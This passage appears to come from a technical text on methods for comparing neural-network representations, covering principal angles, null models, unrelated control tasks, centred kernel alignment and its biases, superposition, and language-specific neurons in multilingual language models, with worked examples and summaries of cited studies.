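Studies that use principal angles still have to choose $k$. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* fixed it in advance. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, it kept one direction for one quantity and two for the other at every stage of training. These directions captured over 90% of the relevant variance at most stages. Fixing $k$ makes the stages comparable, because choosing a new $k$ at each stage to reach 90% would change the chance level as the network changes.

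Another option is to keep only directions that stand out from noise. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied how three language models represent the quantities involved in arithmetic, such as digits and carries. For each quantity, they averaged the activations for every value and found the main directions in which these averages differ. They then shuffled the values among the problems 1,000 times and kept the directions that were stronger than 99% of their shuffled counterparts. These subspaces had a median of 9 dimensions and a maximum of 199. Because the sizes varied so much, a single threshold for a "small" angle would be unfair, so they compared each pair of subspaces with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same sizes.

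Keeping a high percentage of the variance is riskier, because the last few per cent can take hundreds of directions. Two subspaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ must overlap if $a + b$ is greater than the dimension $d$ of the full space, as with the write directions of long neuron lists. They share at least $a + b - d$ dimensions, and each shared dimension produces a principal angle of zero.

Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, ran into this difficulty. They trained vision models on four tasks: recognising objects, faces in good images, faces in poor images, and whole people. For each task they kept enough components to explain 99% of the variance in a 1,568-dimensional space. The largest principal angles between tasks were all below 0.001, so Metz and colleagues concluded that the tasks strongly share features.

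They do not report how many components this took. If two tasks needed 1,000 each, their subspaces would share at least 432 dimensions even if the tasks had nothing in common. The other 568 angles could still be large, so this overlap alone would not explain the result. Dimension counting forces even the largest angle to zero only if one task's subspace fills the whole space. That is possible if the embeddings occupy fewer than 1,568 dimensions in practice and the components that explain 99% of the variance span nearly all of them. Without the component counts, readers cannot tell whether angles this small reflect shared features or subspaces so large that they have to overlap.

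In a more informative test, Metz and colleagues used components from one task to represent the images for another. With about 100 components, they lost less than 0.02 on AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,568-dimensional space don't have to share any directions, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain this result. But random projections also preserve distances between points fairly well, so we would need a comparison with 100 random directions to tell how much the choice of task matters.

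In the same models, a simple linear classifier can also identify which task an image came from with 99.9% accuracy. This is consistent with the small angles because two tasks can occupy different regions of activation space and still vary along the same directions within those regions. Subtracting each task's own average removes the distance between the regions, so principal angles measure only the directions of variation. Small angles therefore don't imply that a later layer would confuse the tasks.

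### Chance within the space a network uses

The chance level $k/d$ assumes that a task's subspace could point anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space, but real activity usually varies much more along some directions than others. Suppose all of a layer's activity is spread evenly across 64 of its 4,096 dimensions. Two unrelated 16-dimensional task subspaces would then have an expected mean squared cosine of $16/64 = 0.25$, which is 64 times the full-space chance level of $16/4096 \approx 0.0039$. Nearly any pair of tasks in that layer would therefore exceed the full-space chance level.

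A better null model draws random subspaces from the network's own distribution of activity, for example by generating random vectors, stretching them to match the covariance of activity pooled over many tasks, and computing the overlap between the subspaces they span. Bushnaq and colleagues did the equivalent for attention heads. For their data-weighted similarity measure, they multiplied random matrices by the same data weights as the real ones, because even unrelated heads may look similar when activity varies along few directions. Without data weighting, random matrices the size of their heads have an expected similarity of 0.143.

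The choice of null model also affects claims of separation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. They used linear regression, rather than PCA on separate tasks, to find where the model tracked each process. The theory predicted two dimensions for each process, or ten in total, and training reduced the activity until about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance. They found that the processes occupied orthogonal subspaces.

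The model's residual stream had 120 dimensions. Two random planes in it would overlap by only $2/120$, or 0.017, on average, so near-orthogonality would be unsurprising. Within the 10 dimensions that the model uses, the expected overlap is $2/10$, or 0.2. An overlap near zero is therefore much stronger evidence of separation than the full width of the stream would suggest.

### Directions common to every input

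Directions that vary with prompt length or format can appear among every task's top components, and measures that weight directions by variance are especially sensitive to them. Suppose two tasks each have 60% of their variance along one common direction and the other 40% spread evenly over 40 directions of their own. At $k = 16$, they share one component out of 16, so the mean squared cosine of the principal angles is 0.06, but the alignment index is 0.8 and the cosine between the covariance matrices is 0.99. If the common direction has nothing to do with either task, the two variance-weighted scores are far more misleading than the principal angles, which they were meant to improve on.

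An obvious remedy is to remove the common directions before the comparison. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, using five categories of request that a model might refuse, including copyrighted material and scams. They showed the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policy, and took the difference between the two activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average difference, so the remaining variation describes how the contrast changes from request to request. For each category, they kept the top two components.

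The researchers expected a general signal for "refuse or comply" to make the categories look alike, so they removed the two pooled components that best tracked the model's preference between these answers. In Llama-3-8B, the mean overlap between categories in the last 12 layers fell from 0.833 to 0.667. But it rose slightly in the other two models of similar size, from 0.246 to 0.266 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 in Mistral-7B. The overlap can rise because PCA replaces the removed components with the next ones, which may overlap more. Since removing a suspected common signal doesn't guarantee a lower overlap, researchers should report the values before and after.

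### How much a task overlaps with itself

As with neuron lists, two estimates of the same task's subspace will not match perfectly. Sharma and colleagues measured the mismatch by bootstrapping. They resampled the requests in each category, with repeats allowed, and repeated the entire analysis. The table gives their mean squared cosines at the eighth layer from the end, after they removed the refuse-or-comply directions.

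| Model | Same category, resampled | Different categories | Random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.538 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.306 | 0.0005 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.0005 |

Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces highly reproducible because resampled versions overlap hundreds of times more than random planes do. But subspaces for different categories also overlap heavily, which makes this result less reassuring. In Mistral, a category's subspace overlaps with a different category's subspace 92% as much as with its own resampled version. The figure is about 78% in Llama and 76% in Gemma.

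With a ceiling of 0.331, an overlap of 0.306 suggests that the two categories are nearly indistinguishable by this method, or that the method is too noisy to tell. Without that ceiling, the same overlap would normally suggest that they are mostly separate. One likely source of noise is the cutoff at two components. If the second and third components have similar variances, changing a few requests can swap their order and change the plane considerably. More requests per category would help separate real differences from this instability.

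Overlap also did not reliably predict how the categories affect one another. When Sharma and colleagues removed one category's subspace from the activations, the effect on another category correlated with the overlap between the two at 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral. Subspaces found by intervention may be better suited than PCA subspaces to studying these effects.

### The need for an unrelated control task

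Even a reliable overlap well above that of a good null model doesn't show that two tasks share something specific to them, because both may use a subspace that the network uses for nearly everything. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found this problem in work on language-model safety, where some proposed defences assume that safety training changes a distinct subspace of a model's weights.

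Researchers compared three weight updates, the changes that training makes to a model's weights, in five Llama and Qwen models. The alignment update turns a base model into one that refuses harmful requests. The "harmful" update came from further training on 4,000 unsafe answers, and the "useful" update from further training on 20,000 mathematics problems. For each update, they kept the directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size. To measure the overlap between two of the resulting subspaces, they summed the squared cosines of the principal angles and divided by the smaller number of dimensions. They call this measure mode subspace overlap. Its chance level for subspaces of $a$ and $b$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space is $\max(a,b)/d$.

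Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they push the model's safety in opposite directions along it. The mathematics update should have overlapped little with either.

Ponkshe and colleagues made the useful and harmful updates themselves, starting from the same aligned model, which could explain part of this. But they also repeated the comparison with models they had trained for safety themselves, using safe answers from the same dataset that supplied the unsafe ones. In those models, the useful and safety updates overlapped the most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did, which is not what we would expect if the overlap came from a shared training recipe or dataset.

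These results suggest a general subspace in which any training has a large effect, and another experiment supports this. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a useful or harmful update that lay along the main directions of the alignment or safety update. Compared with equally large parts along random directions, this part of the useful update improved mathematics more, and this part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. The results don't rule out a narrow safety-specific direction, because an average over many stronger directions could easily hide it.

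Activations showed a similar pattern. Ponkshe and colleagues ran models on mathematics problems and on two separate sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each set. The activation subspaces for every pair of sets overlapped more than expected by chance, but the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

Without the mathematics data, the above-chance overlap between alignment and harmful training would have looked like evidence for a safety subspace. Showing that two tasks share a specific subspace therefore requires an unrelated control task, and the two tasks should overlap more with each other than either does with the control. The control should match their prompt format and length, since a lower overlap might otherwise reflect only those differences. Han and colleagues' four domains would provide many such controls. For example,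 the overlap between mathematics and computer code would be stronger evidence for a specific shared subspace if both overlapped less with grammar tasks in a similar format.

Comparisons between related tasks need a stricter control, because the tasks can share a subspace by depending on the same inputs. Kumar and colleagues found that the angle between subspaces was smaller than expected by chance for 78% to 91% of pairs of arithmetic quantities, depending on the model and the operation. But many of these quantities are calculated from the same digits. In $23 \times 17$, the product of the units digits is 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer and the number to carry. A model that represented only this product would appear to represent the last digit and the carry in the same subspace.

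Kumar and colleagues tested for this by listing related quantities in advance, removing their subspaces, and checking whether the activations for a quantity's values still formed a particular shape, such as a helix. They attributed the shape to the quantity itself only if the evidence for it became stronger after the removal, which happened in 19% of 1,330 cases. They attributed the other 81% to related quantities. This criterion is demanding, and a different list of related quantities could change the figures, but it addresses the possibility that related quantities explain the shape, which an unrelated control task would miss.

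## Comparing representations with centred kernel alignment

Principal angles compare the directions along which activity varies, whereas centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs produce similar activity within each of two sets of units when both receive the same inputs, regardless of those directions. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls CKA one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations. But it can't replace principal angles, because it can be 1 for representations in orthogonal subspaces and close to 0 for representations in the same subspace.

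### The score on a small table

Suppose we want to compare neurons 1 and 2 with neuron 3, and we record all three on four words.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "keys" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| "lock" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "locks" | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 1 distinguishes keys from locks, and neurons 2 and 3 distinguish singular from plural. We first subtract each neuron's average over the four words. This gives one matrix for each set of neurons, with a row for each word:

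$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \\ -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Next, we take the dot product of each row with every row in the same matrix, including itself. This gives two $4 \times 4$ similarity tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. In the first, "key" has a similarity of 2 with itself, 0 with "keys" and "lock", and −2 with "locks". In the second, it has a similarity of 4 with itself and "lock", and −4 with both plurals.

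CKA is the cosine between these tables when each is treated as one long vector. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives 64. The vectors have lengths of 5.66 and 16, so CKA is $64/(5.66 \times 16)$, or 0.71. It is below 1 because neuron 3 responds the same way to keys and locks.

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. With the dot product as the kernel, the score is called linear CKA. We can write it in two equivalent ways:

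$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F\, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The second form uses dot products between neurons instead of between inputs. Neuron 3 has a dot product of 0 with neuron 1 and 8 with neuron 2, so the numerator is $0^2 + 8^2$, which is again 64.

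### What the score ignores

Rotating either representation leaves CKA unchanged, because a rotation preserves every dot product between inputs. Multiplying all of a representation's activity by the same number also has no effect, because the cosine between the two tables of dot products does not depend on the overall scale of either table. Rescaling a single direction does change the score.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues chose these properties when they introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The linear version already existed in statistics as the RV coefficient. Earlier comparisons of networks had used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds correlated combinations of neurons and is also unaffected by the scale of each direction. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with the same invariances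 as CCA gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

One test compared the measures on ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the task was to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA did so 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well.

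CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense for comparing separate networks, since direction 5 in one network has no particular relation to direction 5 in another. But two tasks in one network have a common set of directions that later layers depend on, and CKA discards information about those directions.

### Two counterexamples

Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent variables with a variance of 1, such as the standardised sizes of two quantities in a prompt. One representation carries them on neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron layer, and another carries them on neurons 3 and 4. The dot product between the activations for any two inputs is the same in both representations, so CKA is 1. But the two representations share no directions, and both principal angles between their subspaces are 90 degrees.

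For the reverse case, let both representations use the same two neurons, with activity $(10x, y)$ in one and $(x, 10y)$ in the other. Both fill the whole plane, so both principal angles are 0 degrees. The average product of the first neuron's activity in the two representations is 10, and the same is true of the second neuron. The variances are 100 and 1 in one representation and 1 and 100 in the other, so

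$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10^2 + 10^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}} = \frac{200}{10{,}001} \approx 0.02$$

| First representation | Second representation | Principal angles | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, y, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, x, y)$ | 90°, 90° | 1 |
| $(10x, y)$ | $(x, 10y)$ | 0°, 0° | 0.02 |

In the first case, a later layer that reads only neurons 1 and 2 would receive nothing from the copy, and removing one plane would leave the other intact. In the second case, removing the plane would erase both representations. CKA therefore gives the wrong result in both cases if it is used to judge whether a later layer can use the same weights for two tasks, or whether one intervention would disrupt both.

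Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is more useful than principal angles for comparing two neuron lists. Principal angles are always 90 degrees for disjoint lists from one hidden layer, but CKA can show whether the neurons in the two lists carry similar information about the same prompts. Han and colleagues' ablations suggested that neurons outside a task's list can perform much of the same function, and a high CKA between the listed neurons and a group of unlisted ones would support that.

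Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure should matter little for minimal networks that solve hard tasks, because if two such networks match up to a linear map, their individual neurons must also match. Their theorems cover two networks that solve the same task, so CKA and principal angles can still give different results for two tasks in one network.

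### Large components dominate

In the second counterexample, CKA is low because $x$ accounts for 99% of the variance in one representation and 1% in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights the agreement between each pair of components by how much variance the two components explain. When they compared networks trained to recognise ten kinds of object, the representations in a late layer with 64 units were similar mainly along about 10 dimensions.

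Activity that has nothing to do with a task can therefore hide what two representations share. Suppose one neuron carries $x$, and a second set of neurons carries $x$ and 100 independent noise signals, all with a variance of 1. The numerator is 1, and the second set's table has a length of $\sqrt{101}$ in the same units, so CKA is only 0.10. Replacing the 100 noise signals with a single one that has a variance of 10 gives the same result.

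Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. If they had penalised a high CKA, a network could have kept the reference solution in one subspace and brought CKA arbitrarily close to 0 by adding irrelevant activity elsewhere. They instead used a measure of how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's, which irrelevant activity can't lower in this way.

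A shared signal such as prompt length can raise CKA, as it can other variance-weighted scores. If one neuron set has activity $(10z, x)$ and another has $(10z, y)$, where $z$ is the shared signal, their CKA is 0.9999 even though they have nothing else in common.

### CKA needs matched inputs

Each row of $X$ must correspond to a row of $Y$. For two neuron lists, we can run the model once on a set of prompts and record the activations of both lists. But two tasks usually have different prompts, so nothing determines which arithmetic problem to pair with which sentence about keys.

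Pairing responses arbitrarily can produce almost any CKA score. In the four-word table, neuron 2 has a CKA of 1 with itself. If we instead compare its responses with a copy in which the responses to "keys" and "lock" are swapped, the CKA is 0.

Some tasks have natural pairs, such as "86 + 15" and the same sum in words, or a sentence and its translation. The score then measures whether the model arranges the two sets of inputs similarly. But even a sensible pairing affects the result. If researchers matched grammar and arithmetic prompts by length, a high CKA might only mean that the model represents length in both tasks.

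Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, compare categories of image within one brain region by matching the rows by neuron instead of by image. Apart from how it centres the activity, this version of CKA is the cosine between two covariance matrices, which compares directions of activity. For the pattern copied to neurons 3 and 4, that cosine is 0, whereas ordinary CKA is 1. Researchers who report CKA between two tasks therefore need to say whether they matched inputs or neurons.

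### More neurons than inputs

Uncorrected CKA is too high when neurons outnumber inputs. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of squares, so nothing in it cancels, while positive and negative terms partly cancel in the dot product of two different inputs. With many neurons and few inputs, each input's similarity to itself dominates both tables, and the tables look alike even if the neurons have nothing in common. For independent random activity from $p$ and $q$ neurons on $n$ inputs, the expected score is about

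$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)}}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared random activity from 1,024 units with random activity from 10 to 250,000 units, always on 1,024 inputs. According to the formula, the score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, although the true similarity is zero throughout.

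They found the same problem when they compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that the responses no longer matched the pictures, uncorrected CKA fell only slightly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. A corrected version, which Kornblith and colleagues had already described, leaves out each input's similarity to itself and ranges from −1 to 1. It gave scores of about zero for shuffled data, a small positive score for the real fMRI data and no sign of similarity for the real MEG data.

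Neuron lists are long enough to inflate uncorrected CKA substantially. Han and colleagues' lists contain roughly 2,000 neurons, and their smallest task has 204 pairs of prompts. Two lists of 2,000 neurons with independent random activity would have an uncorrected CKA of 0.91 on 204 prompts. Real neurons are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones and inflate CKA less. Shuffling the prompts for one list would show how much inflation remains.

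### Fewer neurons than dimensions

The correction for inputs leaves an error in the opposite direction. Researchers who record from a brain region reach only a sample of its neurons, and Chun and colleagues show that this makes two representations look less similar than they are. The denominator of CKA compares each representation with itself, so it includes extra terms that pair each sampled neuron with itself, and these make it too large.

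The size of the error depends on how many dimensions the activity fills. Chun and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio $\gamma = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. It equals 10 if the activity is spread evenly over 10 dimensions. If both samples contain $Q$ neurons and both representations have the same participation ratio, the score corrected only for inputs is about

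$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{1 + (\gamma - 1)/Q}$$

With 200 neurons from each of two identical 300-dimensional representations, the score would be 0.40 instead of 1. Adding more inputs would not help.

Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that also leaves out each neuron's comparison with itself. They tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys by comparing random groups of electrodes in the same region of the same animal. Two such groups should have a CKA of 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower scores that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

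The error can make processing look separate when it is not. Chun and colleagues compared the activity for different object categories, matching the activity by neuron. In V1, the first cortical area for vision, the older estimator gave low scores, as if the area already separated the categories, but the new estimator gave scores near 1.

A short list of top neurons could mislead in the same way. A 0.1% cutoff keeps an average of 28 neurons per layer in Qwen2.5-32B. If a layer's activity filled 50 dimensions, two random sets of 28 neurons would score about 0.36, even though both sample the same representation.

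The correction for missing neurons assumes that neurons are sampled at random, so it doesn't strictly apply to a list of top neurons. It isn't needed if the question concerns only the listed neurons, because there is no larger population to estimate. But if the list stands in for all the neurons that a task uses, a low score may only reflect how short the list is, and the correction can't fully fix that.

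### No estimator removes the bias completely

Chun and colleagues' estimator still has a small bias, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that some bias is unavoidable when researchers sample neurons. Their proof uses two uncorrelated response patterns. In one population, every neuron follows the first pattern. In the other, a share $p$ of the neurons follow the first pattern and the rest follow the second. The true CKA between the populations is

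$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

An experimenter who samples $N$ neurons from the mixed population can learn about $p$ only from the number that follow the first pattern. That number has a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate over repeated experiments is a polynomial in $p$. The true CKA is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator is right on average for every value of $p$.

Xiong and colleagues therefore studied a related measure, the centred kernel distance, which is the distance between the two similarity tables instead of the cosine between them. Its square has an unbiased estimator, but the measure changes when overall activity is scaled up or down. They proved that, with $M$ inputs and $N$ neurons from each population, the variance of this estimator shrinks at least as fast as $1/M + 1/N$, up to a constant. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs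 have.

They recommend using about as many inputs as neurons, because the smaller number limits the accuracy. With 2,664 prompts ($M$) and 28 sampled neurons ($N$), $1/M$ is 0.0004 and $1/N$ is 0.036, so more prompts would improve the accuracy very little. This bound applies to the distance, not to CKA, whose variance behaved less regularly in their simulations.

### Superposition can lower similarity scores

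Even when researchers can record every neuron, CKA depends on how a network distributes features over its neurons. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed two networks that represent the same features. Each network has a matrix $A$ that turns the strengths of $n$ features into the activations of $m$ neurons, with $m$ smaller than $n$. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, linear CKA is approximately the cosine between $G_a$ and $G_b$, where each network's matrix $G = A^\top A$ contains the dot product between every pair of its feature directions. The score therefore measures how similarly the two networks pack their features. If the two packings are random and unrelated, the score is about $m/(m+n+1)$, or roughly $m/n$ when there are far more features than neurons. Two such networks with 100 neurons each and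 the same 1,000 features would have a CKA of about 0.09.

Liu and colleagues checked this in simulations with 1,000 features, between 2 and 64 of which were active on any input, and the simulated scores closely matched the formula. Scores could be low even when no information was lost. With 16 active features, for example, they roughly estimate that about 66 neurons are enough to recover all the features exactly.

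The scores can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In another simulation, each network had 1,000 features, but some pairs shared only 70% of them. A pair that shared fewer features could score higher than a pair with identical features if it had more neurons. In one setting, the calculation for random packings gives a score of about 0.20 for two networks with identical features, one with 450 neurons and the other with 150, but about 0.22 for two 450-neuron networks that share only 70% of their features.

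This is nearly the same arithmetic as the error from sampling too few neurons. For 100 neurons and 1,000 dimensions, Chun and colleagues' formula also reduces a true CKA of 1 to about 0.09. They treat the neurons as a sample from a larger population and try to recover the population's score, whereas Liu and colleagues treat them as the whole network and conclude that the score depends on both what the network represents and how it packs that into its neurons.

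Liu and colleagues point out that networks with similar training could pack their features in similar ways, rather than in unrelated random ones. They also note that real features tend to occur together, which their formula ignores. Both would change the size of the effect.

Other similarity measures also depend on how features are packed into neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared networks using measures other than CKA, then repeated the comparison with features from sparse autoencoders in place of neurons. One of their measures, soft matching, pairs the units of two networks so that their responses correlate as strongly as possible. A neuron that mixes three independent features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that represents one of them, so the score falls when two networks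 mix the same features differently.

Using autoencoder features typically raised soft-matching scores. Among small networks trained on 64 artificial features, scores rose for those with 16 or 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, which had fewer features in common. In image-recognition networks, scores rose in both tested layers of a vision transformer, while in ResNet50 they rose in a late layer but fell in a middle one.

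Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's. Predictions of neurons generally improved when the inputs were autoencoder features. But when they used autoencoder features for both networks, the scores fell below those for neurons in all but the small networks with 32 neurons, perhaps, they suggest, because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up. They also caution that an autoencoder might construct new representations instead of recovering the network's own features, so a higher score does not by itself show that two networks share those features.

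## Different neurons, one subspace: multilingual models and speech decoders

A sentence and its translation may share no words but have the same meaning. Suppose a language model processes English and Japanese with different neurons but represents the meaning of both in one subspace. Lists of the important neurons for each language would then suggest two separate pathways, even though both languages lead to the same representation. Multilingual models are a good place to look for real examples of this.

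### How researchers find language-specific neurons

Most studies use a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, researchers count how often its activation is above zero on text in each language, then divide these frequencies by their total to get shares $P_l$ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_l P_l \ln P_l$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Japanese tokens and on 3% of tokens in each of two other languages. Its shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and its score is 0.37. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages scores 1.10. The neurons with the lowest scores count as language-specific.

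Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons. Related languages shared many of them. Swedish had 420 neurons and Danish 431, with 290 in common (Jaccard index 0.52). Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the roughly 4,600 selected neurons, would share about 39. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250 (Jaccard index 0.44). Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan had larger sets, of 681 to 1,492 neurons, which overlapped little with those of languages in Latin script.

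The low overlap between distant languages is partly a product of the method. A neuron that is active in all 21 languages has high entropy, so it is left off every language's list, however important it is. The result also depends on which languages the researchers include. If they compared only Swedish and Danish, a neuron equally active in both would have the highest possible entropy and would no longer count as language-specific.

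A criterion based on importance gives a very different result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, counted a neuron (a row or column of a weight matrix) as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on that language's sentences. Across 20 models and six languages, roughly 0.3% of neurons were related to all six languages, and each language had roughly another 0.3% that were related to it but not to all six. Any two languages therefore share at least about half of the neurons related to each. The paper calls the second group "exclusive", but the group leaves out only neurons common to all six languages, so a neuron related to five of them still counts as exclusive.

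The lists also depend on how researchers define "active". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a gated neuron can distinguish languages through its negative activations, which LAPE treats as inactivity. The paper's method compares each neuron's full range of activations across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the single-language neurons it found did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as changing LAPE's neurons. The method also classified 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese as belonging to several languages, most often Chinese and Japanese.

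*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identified neurons linked to social bias separately in four languages. The lists for different languages overlapped by 6.6% to 30.6%, and the paper concluded that internal representations of bias vary across language and culture. The representations may vary, but the low overlap could also come from different neurons writing the same bias-related direction into the residual stream.

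### Neurons that move activity into and out of a shared region

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect language neurons to a shared representation. Tezuka and Inoue recorded the residual streams of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B at the last token of sentences in English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. In plots of the top two principal components, the languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, came together in the middle layers and separated again near the output. Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the others.

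Tezuka and Inoue proposed that some neurons move activity from a language's own region into a shared one, and that others move it back out. To find them, they calculated the centre $c$ of the target region by averaging activation vectors. They then measured how much closer one neuron's output, $a_i w_i$, brings the stream to that centre:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \left[\cos(x_{\text{mid}} + a_i w_i,\ c) - \cos(x_{\text{mid}},\ c)\right]$$

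For inward neurons, which the paper calls Type-1, $c$ is the average over English sentences and their translations into a given language. Tezuka and Inoue looked for these in layers 1 to 20. For outward neurons, or Type-2, $c$ is the average for that language alone, and they searched layers 21 to 32. Each layer has its own centre $c$. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for each language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. The table gives the Jaccard indices for Llama 3 8B.

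| Languages | Inward neurons | Outward neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Dutch | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Japanese and Italian | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Dutch and Korean | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Italian and Korean | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Japanese and Korean | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Dutch and Italian | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| All four | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The other two models gave similar results, with an overlap across all four languages of 0.30 for inward neurons and 0.08 to 0.09 for outward ones. Overlap among inward neurons rose towards the middle layers, where the languages converge, while overlap among outward neurons fell towards the output, where the languages separate.

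Even the lowest of these values is far above chance. Most outward neurons are in the last layer, which has 14,336 neurons. If all of them were there, two random lists of 1,000 neurons from that layer would still have a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

### What happens without these neurons

In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation normally produce more similar activity than two unrelated sentences do. When Tezuka and Inoue set the 1,000 inward neurons to zero, translations became less alike and this difference shrank sharply. The difference hardly changed when they instead set 1,000 random neurons from the same layers to zero.

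They also tested whether one language's neurons affect how the model processes another. For each language, they computed the cosine similarity between its average activity before and after the deactivation, at layer 20 for inward neurons and at the last layer for outward ones. The table averages these similarities over the four languages.

| Model | Own inward neurons removed | Another language's inward neurons removed | Own outward neurons removed | Another language's outward neurons removed |
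|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Removing another language's inward neurons changed a language's activity as much as removing its own. The effects of removing inward neurons are therefore not language-specific, even for Japanese and Dutch, whose lists share only 56% of their neurons. The outward neurons were more selective in all three models.

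The values near zero for Llama mean that its activity at layer 20 no longer pointed in anything like its usual direction. Without its inward neurons, Llama wrote gibberish, whereas the other two models became less fluent or more repetitive. Damage this severe could disrupt almost any ability. Removing random neurons is a weak control because most neurons have little effect on anything. A better control would remove neurons that write equally large vectors but do not move activity towards the shared centre.

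Results on factual questions also raise doubts about why the inward neurons matter. Tezuka and Inoue took questions that Llama had answered fairly well, with a score of about 0.65 for word overlap with the correct answer. Removing the inward neurons lowered this score by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Removing random neurons lowered it by at most 0.04. If the inward neurons helped mainly by moving activity into the shared region, scores should have fallen least in Italian and Dutch, whose activity starts out closest to that of English. The neurons probably affect the answers in other ways as well.

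### Whether the neurons write into one subspace

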